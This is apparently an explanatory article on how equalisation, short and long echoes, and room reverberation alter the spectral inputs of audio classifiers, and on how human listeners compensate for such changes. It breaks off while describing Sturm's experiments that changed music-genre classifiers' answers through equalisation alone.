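# How equalisation, echoes and other changes of timbre make classifiers fail, and what this shows about learned invariances

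## What do equalisation and delay do to a sound and to a classifier's input?

An audio classifier is a program that labels recordings, for example by musical genre, spoken word or bird species, or as "AI-generated" or "human-made". Many classifiers change their label when someone filters the recording, even when people still recognise it easily. In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, Sturm (2012) filtered a Western swing song that two classifiers had both labelled country. They then labelled filtered versions as disco, pop and reggae, often after changes that a listener would find minor.

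Classifiers fail on filtered sound partly because of what they learned and partly because of how the filter changes the numbers they receive. Turning the bass down and the treble up adds the same set of constants to every moment of a typical classifier's input. Mixing in a copy of the sound delayed by a thousandth of a second has nearly the same effect. If the copy is delayed by a third of a second, each moment of the input instead also contains a fainter version of the sound from a third of a second earlier.

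### Spectrum and timbre

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second for speech and 22,050 or more for music. Any stretch of it equals a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and its spectrum is how much of the sound's energy lies at each frequency. A level in decibels (dB) is ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of powers. Doubling the power adds about 3 dB, and cutting it to a tenth subtracts 10 dB. Nearly everything below depends on the fact that logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

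Timbre is the quality that lets listeners tell apart two sounds of equal pitch, loudness and duration, such as a violin and a clarinet playing the same note. The usual definition comes from the American National Standards Institute, which adds that timbre depends primarily on the spectrum, but also on sound pressure and on how the sound changes over time. *Four Distinctions for the Auditory "Wastebasket" of Timbre* (Siedenburg and McAdams, 2017) quotes the psychologist Albert Bregman's complaint that this doesn't define timbre and only names whatever is neither loudness nor pitch.

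They also insist that timbre belongs to the listener's perception and not to the physical sound. A filter changes the spectrum unless its gain is the same at every frequency, but whether and how much the timbre changes depends on hearing, and can't be determined by measuring the signal alone. A single instrument can also produce different spectra. A bassoon has strong high partials (the component tones above its fundamental) when played very loudly and weak ones when played softly.

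They also argue that listeners hear a bass drum, a handclap and a synthesiser as separate events, each with its own timbre, so there is no single hip-hop timbre. A music classifier that computes one spectrum for the whole mixture does not separate these events.

### Filters, impulse responses and reverberation

A linear time-invariant filter scales and delays each frequency by amounts that do not change over time. Equalisers with fixed settings are filters of this kind, as are fixed echoes, most microphones, and a room in which nothing moves. Added noise, distortion, pitch shifting, and compressors that turn down loud passages are not.

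If someone feeds such a filter a single click, what comes out is its impulse response, h. This determines the filter completely, because a recording is just a long row of clicks of different heights, and each one sets off its own scaled copy of h. The output y is the sum of all those copies:

y(t) = Σₛ h(s) · x(t - s)

Here x is the original sound and t and s count samples. The operation is called convolution. In terms of frequency it becomes much simpler:

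Y(f) = H(f) · X(f)

X(f) and Y(f) are the sound's spectra before and after filtering. H(f) is the filter's frequency response, which is the spectrum of its impulse response. At each frequency f, H(f) is a complex number whose magnitude gives the gain and whose angle gives the delay.

A room's effect on sound can be described in the same way. *Speech dereverberation constrained on room impulse response characteristics* (2024) models a reverberant signal as the dry signal convolved with the room's impulse response, assuming that the source and microphone don't move and that there is no added noise. The impulse response starts with the sound that travels straight to the microphone, followed by a few separate reflections from nearby surfaces, and then by decaying reflections too dense to hear individually. The reflections make the sound persist, which is called reverberation.

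### From waveform to label

Most classifiers cut the waveform into short overlapping frames and compute a spectrum for each, a procedure called the short-time Fourier transform. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, used frames of 1,024 samples, which last 46 milliseconds (ms) at 22,050 samples per second, and started a new frame every 512 samples. Each frame yields 513 magnitudes. A 46 ms frame cannot separate frequencies much closer together than about 22 Hz (1/0.046 s). Shorter frames locate events more precisely in time but separate frequencies less well.

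The next step pools these fine frequencies into a few dozen bands, spaced roughly as the ear spaces them. A common formula for the spacing is

mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

which puts 1,000 Hz at 1,000 mel and 8,000 Hz at only 2,840 mel. Of a set of evenly spaced bands covering 0 to 8 kHz, half therefore lie below about 1.8 kHz. The result, energy by band and by frame, is the mel spectrogram.

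The pooling does more than make the input smaller. Stretching a sound in time by one per cent moves a partial at 200 Hz by 2 Hz and one at 5,000 Hz by 50 Hz, which can be enough that it no longer overlaps its old position. Andén and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, showed that averaging over mel bands, which widen with frequency, makes the representation stable under such small stretches. The averaging also loses information, and it loses more as the frame gets longer. They give this as the reason mel spectrograms usually use frames of about 25 ms.

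Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization…*, describe the whole chain for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper divides the audio into 25 ms frames, with a new one every 10 ms, measures the energy in 80 mel bands, and then takes the logarithm of each band's energy. This turns thirty seconds of speech into a grid of 3,000 by 80 numbers.

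Some systems then apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the log-mel values of a frame as a sum of cosine shapes. The weights of those shapes are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. The first coefficient reflects overall level, the second reflects the tilt between low and high bands, and later ones describe increasingly fine ripples. Li, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *An Overview of Noise-Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, called MFCCs the most widely used acoustic features at the time.

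Classifiers differ a good deal in what they do next. One of the two genre classifiers that Sturm tested computes 40 MFCCs and some other measurements in 46 ms frames, then takes their means and variances over three seconds. It uses these as input to many one-question decision trees, whose votes determine the genre. Kereliuk and colleagues trained neural networks that give each frame, or each block of 100 frames, a probability for every genre. They averaged these probabilities over the excerpt and chose the genre with the highest average.

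*MetaPerch* (Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer, 2026) describes a current system for identifying animals by their calls. The system feeds the spectrogram of a five-second window into a network designed for images, which produces an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the input. A linear classifier then predicts the species from the embedding. The audio language model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) starts from 128 log-mel values every 10 ms, condenses them into one embedding for each 80 ms, and passes these embeddings to the language model where text would go.

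The back end has changed from voting trees to language models, but the front end has changed little, so one calculation covers most of these systems.

### A filter adds a constant to every frame

Let X(n, f) be the spectrum of frame n before filtering and Y(n, f) the spectrum after it. If the impulse response is short compared with the frame, the multiplication rule holds frame by frame:

Y(n, f) = H(f) · X(n, f)

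Square the magnitudes and take logarithms:

log|Y(n, f)|² = log|X(n, f)|² + log|H(f)|²

There is no n in the last term. Whatever the music or the speaker is doing, the filter adds the same number at frequency f to every frame. Write L(n, f) for the log-spectrum of the original and c(f) for log|H(f)|². Averaged over all frames, the log-spectrum moves from its old mean, L̄(f), to L̄(f) + c(f). The deviation of a frame from that mean does not move at all:

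[L(n, f) + c(f)] - [L̄(f) + c(f)] = L(n, f) - L̄(f)

The filter therefore changes neither the spread of the frames over time, by any measure, nor the difference between one frame and the next. The same is true of MFCCs. Because the cosine transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, the filter adds the same vector to every frame's coefficients. In a system that stores the mean and variance of each MFCC, the filter shifts the means and leaves the variances unchanged.

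A filter adds a fixed offset to each input only if the inputs are log magnitudes. Kereliuk and colleagues gave their networks plain magnitudes, so a filter multiplies each of the 513 inputs by |H(f)|, which scales both its mean and its spread. They also standardised the inputs using averages from the training set, but this does not undo a filter, because the same averages apply to every recording, filtered or not. Subtracting each recording's own mean from its log spectrum does remove the offset, but it also removes any information about the recording in its average spectrum.

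### A label that flips

A toy classifier with two bands shows how a constant can change an answer. It takes the average level of a low band and of a high band, in dB, and computes

score = 0.1 × (low - high) - 0.4

The classifier outputs "hip hop" if the score is above zero. Suppose that in four frames of a track, the low band is at 60, 50, 64 and 54 dB, with a mean of 57 dB. In the same frames, the high band is at 50, 42, 52 and 44 dB, with a mean of 47 dB. The difference between the means is 10 dB, which gives a score of +0.6, so the classifier outputs "hip hop".

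A modest equalisation that cuts the lows by 4 dB and raises the highs by 4 dB changes the means to 53 and 51. The difference shrinks to 2 dB, the score falls to -0.2, and the label flips. The rhythm is unchanged, and the low band still jumps by 14 dB between the second and third frames.

For any score that is a weighted sum of average log levels, the change is easy to predict. A filter that adds c₁, c₂ and so on to the bands changes a score with weights w₁, w₂ and so on by

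w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

which in the example is 0.1 × (-4) + (-0.1) × 4 = -0.8. It follows that the toy classifier withstands some filters perfectly. Turn the volume up by 10 dB and the two terms cancel, because the weights sum to zero. The classifier is deaf to loudness and very sensitive to tone, and someone who tested it only with the volume control would call it robust.

It also cannot undo the change, because a track recorded with 2 dB more bass than treble gives it the same input as a bassier track that someone has filtered down to that 2 dB difference. Telling the two apart requires information from elsewhere in the signal.

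### Invariance, equivariance and covariate shift

Let T be a transformation, say one particular equaliser setting, let x be a recording, and let F(x) be the label that a classifier gives it. The label is invariant to T if

F(Tx) = F(x) for every x.

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) extends this to a finite list of transformations by requiring the same output for all of them. That suits experiments well, since they can't test every possible filter and their results concern only the settings tested.

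Invariance to T is desirable only when T is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it leaves the correct label unchanged. Cutting everything below 300 Hz does not change which word a person spoke, but it could well change the correct label if the task is to detect whether a recording came over a telephone.

The embedding φ(x) is invariant to T if φ(Tx) = φ(x). This is a stronger condition than invariance of the label when the classifier computes the label from the embedding alone, because the label can't change unless the embedding does, but the embedding can change without changing the label. For example, if we treat the two levels in the toy example as a small embedding, cutting the lows by 1 dB and raising the highs by 1 dB changes the embedding and lowers the score from +0.6 to +0.4, but the label is still hip hop. An input can therefore move most of the way to the boundary while its label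 stays the same.

Equivariance means that the embedding changes in a predictable way:

φ(Tx) = M(φ(x))

where the map M depends on T but not on x. Log-mel values under a filter are an example, as long as the constant-offset rule holds, and M simply adds c. Invariance is the special case in which M does nothing. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) points out that some such M exists whenever the embedding is invertible, since one can go back to the input, transform it, and embed it again. So the bare existence of M is not worth much. What matters in practice is whether M is simple enough for the next stage, often a linear classifier, to cope with.

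*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) gives a more formal version, which requires the transformations to form a group, so each must have an inverse. Filters with nonzero gain at every frequency qualify, because applying H₁ and then H₂ gives the filter H₁H₂, and 1/H undoes H. A filter that removes everything above 4 kHz does not qualify, because no later boost can restore what it removed. This cut destroys information that an offset would preserve, so a classifier that relied on the missing band cannot be invariant to its removal, even if it is invariant to offsets.

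Covariate shift, the last of these terms, describes data and not a network. Test inputs follow a different distribution from training inputs, while the relation of input to label stays the same:

p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_test(label | x) = p_train(label | x)

MetaPerch is in a similar situation. Its training data come largely from recordings that volunteers made of particular animals with phones and other everyday devices, but it is meant for recordings from unattended field recorders, which have more background noise and more overlapping calls. The comparison is imperfect because, as Chasmai and colleagues note, the mix of species and places also changes.

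Whether the term fits filtered audio depends on what the classifier receives. The assumption is reasonable for whole recordings, since the same waveform should have the same genre label wherever it appears, but it can fail for a summary of the recording. If tracks with a 2 dB difference between bass and treble were seldom hip hop in training, and someone then filters a collection of hip hop to reduce the difference to 2 dB, the relation between the difference and the label changes, even though the relation between recording and label does not. A classifier that kept only the difference would then mislabel nearly all the filtered tracks, despite having been right about its training data.

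### Where the constant-offset rule breaks down

Noise is the commonest spoiler. If noise enters after the filter, as the hiss of a microphone's electronics does, Li and colleagues give the log-mel value of the distorted sound, leaving out a small term for the relative phase of sound and noise, as

y = x + h + log(1 + exp(n - x - h))

where x, h and n are the log energies of the sound, the filter and the noise in one band. When the sound is far above the noise the last term vanishes and the offset is exact. When it is not, the noise fills in. Take noise at 30 dB, a loud frame at 60 dB, a quiet frame at 30 dB, and a filter that cuts the band by 10 dB. The loud frame drops by almost the full 10 dB. The quiet one, which with its noise measured 33 dB, drops only to 30.4. The gap between them shrinks from 27 dB to less than 20, so the spread over time has changed after all.

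Software can also impose a floor. Ahadzi and colleagues describe how Whisper's front end sets a floor 80 dB below the loudest point of the recording, raises every value below it to that level, and then rescales the rest. If a filter boosts the bass by 12 dB in a recording whose loudest point is a bass note, the floor rises by 12 dB in every band. Faint treble that was 75 dB below the old peak is now below the floor, so it disappears from the input even though the filter didn't change it.

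The rule also requires the filter's gain to be roughly constant within each mel band. Otherwise, as Li and colleagues show, the band's gain is an average of |H(f)|² weighted by the sound's energy at each frequency, so the gain varies from frame to frame. Suppose a filter multiplies power by 4 in the lower half of a band and leaves the upper half unchanged. A note whose partial falls in the lower half gains 6 dB, a note in the upper half gains nothing, and a sound with energy spread evenly across the band gains 4 dB. The filter therefore changes the pattern of levels in a melody that moves through the band. Narrow notches and resonances have this effect, but gentle tone controls hardly do.

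Multiplying each frame's spectrum by the filter's frequency response is an approximation that requires the impulse response to be shorter than the frame. A microphone's impulse response is usually short enough, but a room's usually isn't. A single echo is the simplest case that shows the difference.

### A short delay is an equaliser

Add to a sound a copy of itself, delayed by τ and scaled by g:

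y(t) = x(t) + g · x(t - τ)

Smith (2010), in *Feedforward Comb Filters*, treats this as a physical model of one discrete echo. The delay is the extra time that the reflected sound needs for its longer path, and g is below 1 because sound weakens as it spreads and as air absorbs it. (Air absorbs high frequencies more, so a faithful model would also dull the copy a little.)

Delaying a sine wave of frequency f by τ turns its phase by 2πfτ. The frequency response is therefore

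H(f) = 1 + g · e^(-i2πfτ)

and its squared magnitude is

|H(f)|² = (1 + g·cos 2πfτ)² + (g·sin 2πfτ)² = 1 + g² + 2g·cos(2πfτ)

The delayed copy arrives in step with the original and adds to it at frequencies where the delay τ equals a whole number of cycles. Halfway between these frequencies, the copy arrives inverted and partly cancels the original. The gain therefore rises and falls with frequency, with peaks 1/τ apart that look like the teeth of a comb on a graph, which is why this is called a comb filter.

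With τ = 1 ms and g = 0.5 the peaks lie at 0, 1,000, 2,000 Hz and so on. The gain there is 1.5 in amplitude, or +3.5 dB. The dips lie at 500, 1,500, 2,500 Hz and so on, with an amplitude gain of 0.5, or -6 dB. In air, 1 ms corresponds to a detour of about 34 cm, which a reflection from a desk can easily supply. The depth of the comb depends only on g, and Smith plots it for several values in *Feedforward Comb Filter Amplitude Response* (2010). In decibels the formula gives:

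| Strength of the copy, g | Peaks | Dips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.8 dB | -0.9 dB |
| 0.5 | +3.5 dB | -6.0 dB |
| 0.9 | +5.6 dB | -20 dB |
| 1 | +6.0 dB | complete cancellation |

A delay of 1 ms is much shorter than a frame of 25 or 46 ms, so the comb acts on each frame like any other short filter and adds a fixed pattern of peaks and dips to the log-spectrum. The delay effect therefore changes the classifier's input in the same way as equalisation. Delaying the whole sound without mixing it with the original would change almost nothing, because |H(f)|² would equal 1 at every frequency, the offset would be zero, and the sound would only start slightly later.

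Somewhat longer delays put the comb's peaks closer together, and the mel bands begin to average them out. At 10 ms the peaks are 100 Hz apart. In an 80-band front end that covers 0 to 8 kHz, a band near 200 Hz is about 55 Hz wide, narrow enough for the peaks and dips to still show. A band near 6 kHz is about 400 Hz wide and covers four of each. If energy fills that band evenly, the comb only raises its level by the average gain, 1 + g², which is 1 dB for g = 0.5.

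### A long delay changes the pattern in time

If τ is 300 ms and g is still 0.5, the formula for |H(f)|² still holds for the recording as a whole. The peaks are still +3.5 dB, but they are now 3.3 Hz apart, and a 46 ms frame cannot separate frequencies closer than about 22 Hz. In general, the peaks are 1/τ apart and a frame of length N resolves about 1/N. The comb is therefore visible within a frame only if the delay is shorter than the frame, which is the same as the condition on the impulse response.

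What the classifier receives instead is a copy further along. With a new frame every 23 ms, 300 ms is about 13 frames, and so

Y(n, f) ≈ X(n, f) + g · X(n - 13, f)

Suppose a single handclap is followed by near-silence 60 dB below it, and a delay adds an echo thirteen frames later, 6 dB below the clap. The frame that holds the clap does not change, but the level in the frame that holds the echo rises by 54 dB, so the echo does not add the same constant to every frame. It changes both the mean over time and the spread, and features that measure rhythm or decay now reflect a second clap that was not in the original sound. Subtracting the recording's mean would cancel the 1 ms comb, but it does not cancel the effect of this echo.

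Sustained sounds are an exception. An organ note that lasts three seconds is still sounding when its echo arrives, and the two overlap at the same frequency for most of the note's length. During the overlap, the note's level shifts by a steady amount between +3.5 and -6 dB. The amount depends on the exact pitch, and a change of 1.7 Hz is enough to go from a peak to a dip. The echo can therefore change an organ note's level without being heard as an echo, whereas it can add a second stroke to a drum sound and leave the spectrum almost unchanged.

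Rooms combine the two effects. Li, Girin and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation of the Direct-Path Relative Transfer Function for Supervised Sound-Source Localization*, replace the single multiplication by a sum over earlier frames:

Y(n, f) ≈ H₀(f)·X(n, f) + H₁(f)·X(n - 1, f) + H₂(f)·X(n - 2, f) + …

The first term covers the direct sound and perhaps a few early reflections, and it colours the spectrum as an equaliser does. The other terms cover the tail, which fills the gaps between syllables or notes with the decaying sound of earlier ones. With a room response of half a second and a new frame every 10 ms, about fifty terms matter. This is still a simplification. *Speech dereverberation constrained on room impulse response characteristics* also gives the exact formula, in which energy leaks between frequencies as well as between frames.

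How much of a room's effect is colour and how much is smearing also depends on the length of the classifier's analysis window. *Monaural source separation* (2021) notes that the multiplication rule becomes less accurate as the window gets shorter. If a reflection arrives 35 ms after the direct sound, it falls within a 46 ms frame and acts roughly as a comb filter, but it falls outside a 25 ms frame and acts as an echo.

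## How well do people recognise sounds through filters, echoes and rooms?

Listeners face the same ambiguity as the toy classifier. A vowel with weak bass may have been spoken that way, or it may have lost its bass in a telephone line or a room. If people could never tell which had happened, a filter would change what they recognise too, and a classifier that changed its answer would not clearly be wrong. In experiments, people do correct for filters and rooms, but only partly, and mostly by using the surrounding sound.

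### A filtered vowel on its own

Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the spectral peaks that resonances of the mouth and throat produce. The lowest peak, the first formant, is lower in "bit" than in "bet". In *Influence of transmission channel characteristics on perceived vowel quality*, Watkins, Pattison and Darwin (1986) synthesised seven vowels that ran from one to the other in steps of 21 Hz. Each lasted 56 ms, not much longer than a single classifier frame. Twelve people heard the vowels unfiltered and through ten filters, and identified each as the vowel in "bit" or "bet".

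Filters that cut the bass progressively, by up to 30 dB at 250 Hz, made listeners choose the "bet" vowel for sounds they would otherwise have identified as the "bit" vowel. Filters that lowered all frequencies below about 1 kHz equally shifted their answers towards "bit". Eight listeners made much the same errors when the vowel came between two "y" sounds, whose gliding formants might have helped them detect the filter. Because the filter varied at random from trial to trial, Watkins and colleagues concluded that listeners cannot compensate for a filter that changes unpredictably.

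Short echoes colour a vowel in the same way, and may change which vowel a listener hears even if the listener doesn't notice the echo. When a single echo follows speech by less than about 20 ms, people hear one voice and no echo. *Coloration and speech perception* (Watkins, 1999) describes an experiment that added early reflections to each test vowel, with a spectrum that shifted it towards another vowel. Listeners tended to hear that other vowel, even when the reflections reached the two ears with a different time difference from the direct sound.

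### Correcting for a filter with the help of neighbouring sounds

Outside the laboratory, a filter usually stays the same for much longer than one vowel, so in later experiments Watkins played a filtered phrase before an unfiltered test vowel. Listeners heard the vowel as if it had passed through the inverse of the phrase's filter. For example, the vowel seemed to have too little bass after a phrase with too much.

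Listeners make this error because they correct for a filter that was applied to the phrase but not to the vowel. If the vowel had come through the same bass-heavy filter, the same correction would have cancelled the filter's effect. Experimenters create the mismatch because the size of the error measures the size of the correction, and they seldom test matching filters directly. Watkins, Pattison and Darwin tried to, playing twelve listeners a spoken sentence before each filtered vowel. The vowel boundary did not move in any condition, even after an unfiltered sentence, where the earlier error should have reappeared, so the result is not evidence for or against compensation.

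In *Predicting contrast effects following reliable spectral properties in speech perception*, Stilp, Anderson and Winn (2015) measured how strong a filter must be to have this effect. Their 56 listeners, in four groups, heard the sentence "Please say what this vowel is" and, 50 ms later, a vowel from a ten-step series between "bit" and "bet". The filter boosted frequencies in the sentence either below or above the range of the vowels' first formants. Listeners answered "bet" more often after a boost below that range and "bit" more often after a boost above it. The table gives the distance between the two resulting vowel boundaries, in steps of the series.

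| Boosted region | +5 dB | +10 dB | +15 dB | +20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz wide | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 300 Hz wide | 0.78 | 1.24 | 1.80 | 1.54 |

Only the narrow 5 dB boost had no significant effect. Four further filters, shaped like the difference between the two vowels' spectra, shifted the boundary by 0.4 to 0.9 steps. Across all twelve conditions, the shift grew with the filter's average power (a correlation of 0.74), so the correction is graded and even a mild equaliser setting triggers it. The correction is also small. Each step moves the first formant by 13 to 20 Hz, so the largest shift was about 24 to 36 Hz in a series that spans 120 to 180 Hz. This is enough to change which vowel people hear when the sound is near the boundary, but not when it is a clear "bit".

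The simplest of several proposed mechanisms is adaptation, in which nerve cells that respond to a boosted frequency tire and respond less to the next sound. Watkins found such an effect after steady filtered noise, but it vanished when the noise and the vowel went to different ears. A filtered phrase had a much larger effect, which weakened but did not disappear when the test word went to the opposite ear. The effect also weakened when the phrase and the test word seemed to come from different directions, as expected if the brain corrects only sounds that share a channel. Even a filtered phrase *after* the test word had a small influence, which adaptation cannot explain because it affects only later sounds. Watkins therefore concluded that most of the correction happens in the brain rather than the ear.

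Stilp and colleagues emphasise contrast, meaning that hearing exaggerates the difference between a sound and the average spectrum of what came before, whatever the source of either. In the experiments they review, sequences of plain tones shifted how listeners heard the vowel that followed, even though tones carry no trace of a speaker's voice.

The same calculation can fit either account. Watkins and Makin simulated the correction by filtering a signal with the inverse of its long-term average spectrum. On a log scale, this amounts to subtracting the recording's mean spectrum, the step that removes a filter's constant offset from a classifier's input. The simulation altered test sounds in ways that resembled what listeners hear after a filtered phrase.

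Besides the average spectrum of the surrounding speech, listeners apparently pick up something else about the speaker. Watkins and Boein (1994), in *The influence of speaker normalisation and transmission channel compensation on vowel identification*, placed words such as "pot", "putt" and "pet" from one natural voice inside a sentence spoken by another, which made listeners confuse some of the vowels. They then equalised the sentence to the average spectrum of the word's own speaker, which should have removed the extra confusions if listeners relied on the average spectrum alone. With twelve listeners, errors fell for a man's words in a woman's sentence, but a woman's words in a man's sentence were as confusing as before.

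### Separating a sound from its room

Subtracting an average cannot remove a long echo or a reverberant tail. A listener receives only the source convolved with the room's impulse response, and countless pairs of source and room could produce the same signal. Traer and McDermott (2016), in *Statistics of natural reverberation enable perceptual separation of sound and space*, asked whether real rooms are alike enough for a listener to guess the right pair.

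Researchers texted seven volunteers 24 times a day for two weeks to ask where they were, then measured the impulse responses of 271 of the 301 places named, from restaurants and cars to forests. The impulse responses followed a similar pattern even though the places differed greatly. After about 50 ms, the separate reflections merged into a noise-like tail, which decayed by a constant number of decibels per second within each frequency band. The tail lasted longest between 200 and 2,000 Hz, and its decay time varied more with frequency in more reverberant places. Most of the sites were around Boston, but recordings from elsewhere fit the same pattern.

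Traer and McDermott then made artificial tails out of noise. Twenty-two listeners heard pairs of sounds, one with a real room's impulse response and the other with an artificial one, and tried to pick the real room. When the artificial tail decayed as real rooms do, the listeners did no better than chance, whether the source was a click, speech or synthetic noise. They easily spotted tails that faded along the wrong curve, ran backwards, or kept their high frequencies longest. In *Sensory and Perceptual Decisional Processes Underlying the Perception of Reverberant Auditory Environments* (García-Lázaro and Teng, 2024), 20 listeners heard speech with real reverberation and with synthetic versions of varying realism, and judged about 75% of the samples correctly.

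Two further experiments (with 14 listeners each, to judge by the published statistics) tested whether people separate a sound's source from the room's reverberation. In one, people heard three unfamiliar noises, each at a different simulated distance in the same room, and had to say which source differed from the other two. In the other, all three sources differed and people had to pick out the one from a different room. They beat chance at both tasks, but did worse at identifying the odd source when the reverberation decayed unnaturally, even though the experimenters had matched natural and unnatural reverberation for how much they distorted the sound. A computer model that only compared the three reverberant signals also beat chance in the source task, but the type of decay made little difference to its performance. Traer and McDermott infer that listeners estimate source and room separately,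 using knowledge of how natural rooms decay. The evidence is indirect, and telling noises apart is easier than naming them, but it is hard to see why natural decay would help someone who only compared the signals.

Speech experiments also show that listeners take the room into account. "Stir" differs from "sir" partly in a brief dip in level at the "t", which reverberation can fill in. Watkins, Raimond and Makin (2011) report that how much listeners compensate for reflections in the test word depends on the reflections in the surrounding speech. Watkins had earlier used time-reversed reverberation to show that this compensation depends on tails that follow a sound, as they do in real rooms. Beeston and colleagues (2014) also cite work by Zahorik and colleagues in which people became better at detecting fluctuations in level in a room after listening there.

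### Where recognition gives way

Mild changes of timbre do little to impair speech recognition. Watkins, Pattison and Darwin remark that a general boost of the high frequencies hardly affects listeners, although it can make programs fail if they identify vowels by matching them to stored spectra. According to *Cortical adaptation to sound reverberation*, people with healthy hearing still recognise speech and other sounds in mild to moderate reverberation, but strong reverberation can impair speech recognition, pitch discrimination and the ability to locate a sound.

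People's ability to recognise everyday sounds in reverberation varies more from sound to sound. Traer and McDermott (2018), in *Human recognition of environmental sounds is not always robust to reverberation*, asked people to name recordings of sounds such as footsteps, animals, vehicles and hammering, without a list of answers to choose from. Each person heard half of the sounds with reverberation. It only slightly reduced recognition of loud sounds that people usually hear indoors, but made sounds that are normally quiet, or normally outdoors, much harder to name. Adding the same room's reverberation to a test set can therefore leave one label valid and make another unreliable, and an average over all sounds would hide this difference.

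Some of the evidence on how people cope with losses in particular frequency regions comes from simulations of cochlear implants, which convey sound through a small number of frequency channels. Shannon, Zeng and Wygonski, in *Speech recognition with altered spectral distribution of envelope cues*, describe a simulation that splits speech into four bands, keeps only the slow changes in each band's level, and imposes them on bands of noise. In a related simulation with normal-hearing listeners, *Vowel and consonant confusions from spectrally manipulated stimuli*, removing some frequency ranges significantly lowered vowel recognition but not consonant recognition. Distorting those ranges lowered vowel recognition as much as removing them. These simulations degrade speech more than a band-limiting filter does, because they also discard the fine structure of the voice.

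Recognition falls more steeply when speech is smeared in time. *Perceptual Restoration of Temporally Distorted Speech in L1 vs. L2* tested speech from which all fluctuations faster than a chosen rate had been removed. Native speakers wrote down 95% of the words correctly when fluctuations up to 16 Hz remained, 85% at 8 Hz, 44% at 4 Hz and 17% at 1 Hz. Non-native speakers started at 50% and fell to 5%. Reverberation also weakens these fluctuations but, unlike this procedure, leaves tails that listeners can use.

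Someone who already knows what a recording contains is a poor judge of how recognisable it is through a filter, an echo or a room. In *Rapid tuning shifts in human auditory cortex enhance speech intelligibility*, seven people with electrodes on the surface of the brain heard a sentence filtered so heavily that they could not understand it, then the clean version, then the filtered one again. They understood the filtered version the second time. A researcher who adjusts an effect while listening to familiar recordings always has the same kind of prior knowledge.

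### Labels that depend on timbre

A filter can also change a sound's correct label without preventing recognition, because some labels, such as instrument names, partly describe timbre. In an experiment that Stilp and colleagues review, listeners judged notes from a series between French horn and tenor saxophone. After hearing speech or a string quintet filtered to resemble the horn's spectrum, they heard the notes as more like a saxophone. People therefore use spectral balance as one cue to tell these two instruments apart, and an equaliser that imposed one instrument's balance on the other would alter that cue.

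Sound quality depends on the filter even more directly. Watkins recounts a lecture-hall demonstration in which a presenter walked among the audience with a small, tinny loudspeaker while a large, good one at the front played the same signal. The audience heard all the sound coming from the small speaker, with the full tone of the large one, until the presenter switched the large one off. The words or tune would be the same through either speaker, but a classifier that rates production quality should rate the two differently.

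Reverberation affects the mood of music. In *Reverberation time and musical emotion in recorded music listening*, Wilkie and Harrison (2025) gave a solo flute piece and a solo viola piece eight reverberation times each (the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB), from 0.5 seconds, as in a living room, to 8 seconds, as in a cathedral. They left the first 80 ms of the impulse response unchanged, so the versions differed in their tails. In an online test, 109 people listened to pairs of versions over their own headphones and made 15,070 comparisons, each time choosing the version that made them feel a given emotion more strongly.

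Longer reverberation raised three of the five emotions that the questionnaire groups as "sublimity": transcendence, wonder and nostalgia. Tenderness and peacefulness did not change reliably, nor did sadness, tension or joyful activation, and feelings of power weakened slightly. Wilkie and Harrison turned the choices into a score for each version. In their model, the probability of choosing one version over another is

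P = 1 / (1 + e^(-d))

where d is the difference between their scores. The score for transcendence rose by 0.21 per second of reverberation. Between the 1-second and 8-second versions d is therefore about 1.47, and P about 0.81, where 0.5 would mean no effect. The same calculation gives 0.71 for wonder and 0.67 for nostalgia.

Both pieces were slow, solo and classical, so the result may not carry over to a dance track. Listeners also reported what they felt, whereas a mood classifier usually labels what the music expresses. Mo and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Wilkie and Harrison, asked listeners what they perceived. Single instruments sounded more mysterious and romantic with more reverberation, and more comic with none.

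### When to call a change irrelevant

These results support treating a manipulation as irrelevant to a task, at a given strength, if people who hear only the altered recording choose the same labels about as often as people who hear only the original. Both groups should hear clips of the length that the classifier receives, because listeners can correct for some filters when they hear ten seconds of music but not when they hear a twentieth of a second. If listeners give the official genre to 90% of the clean excerpts and 88% of the filtered ones, a classifier that falls from 90% to 40% has failed on music that people can still label. If the listeners also fall to 45%, the filter has removed or changed what the label refers to.

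A small listening panel can rule out a large drop in human recognition but not a slight one. With 100 independent answers for each version and scores near 90%, chance alone produces differences of up to about 8 percentage points.

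## Can equalisation alone change what a music classifier says?

Between 2012 and 2014, Bob Sturm, Fabien Gouyon and colleagues changed the answers of several music classifiers using only equalisation. They could lower a system's benchmark score to chance or raise it to nearly perfect, while listeners still heard the same singing or style. All of these systems are now obsolete, and their error rates are no guide to those of current ones. The reasoning behind the experiments is still relevant, but its weakness is that the experimenters tried many filters and kept the ones that worked.

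### One song, ten genres

Genre recognition was then a popular test of music software, and GTZAN was the most used public dataset for it. GTZAN has 100 thirty-second excerpts in each of ten genres. In *The State of the Art Ten Years After a State of the Art*, Sturm (2014) counted about 100 published works that used the dataset. Outside his own papers, he found only five that showed any sign that someone had listened to even part of it.

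For the 2012 experiment, Sturm rebuilt two of the strongest systems. One, AdaBFFs, is the system of voting decision trees, trained for 2,500 rounds. The other, SRCAM, passes thirty seconds of music through a model of the ear and measures how strongly each frequency channel fluctuates at eight rates, from 2 to 256 times a second. This gives a vector x of 768 numbers. SRCAM then tries to rebuild x from a small number of training excerpts:

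x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the vectors of the training excerpts, and most of the weights a are zero or close to it. SRCAM next rebuilds x from the country excerpts alone, keeping their weights, then from the disco excerpts alone, and so on. It outputs the genre whose reconstruction of x has the smallest error.

Sturm tested both systems by cross-validation, training each on part of a dataset, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different parts until every excerpt had been tested. Over ten repetitions, AdaBFFs classified 77.6% of the excerpts correctly and SRCAM 82.0%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

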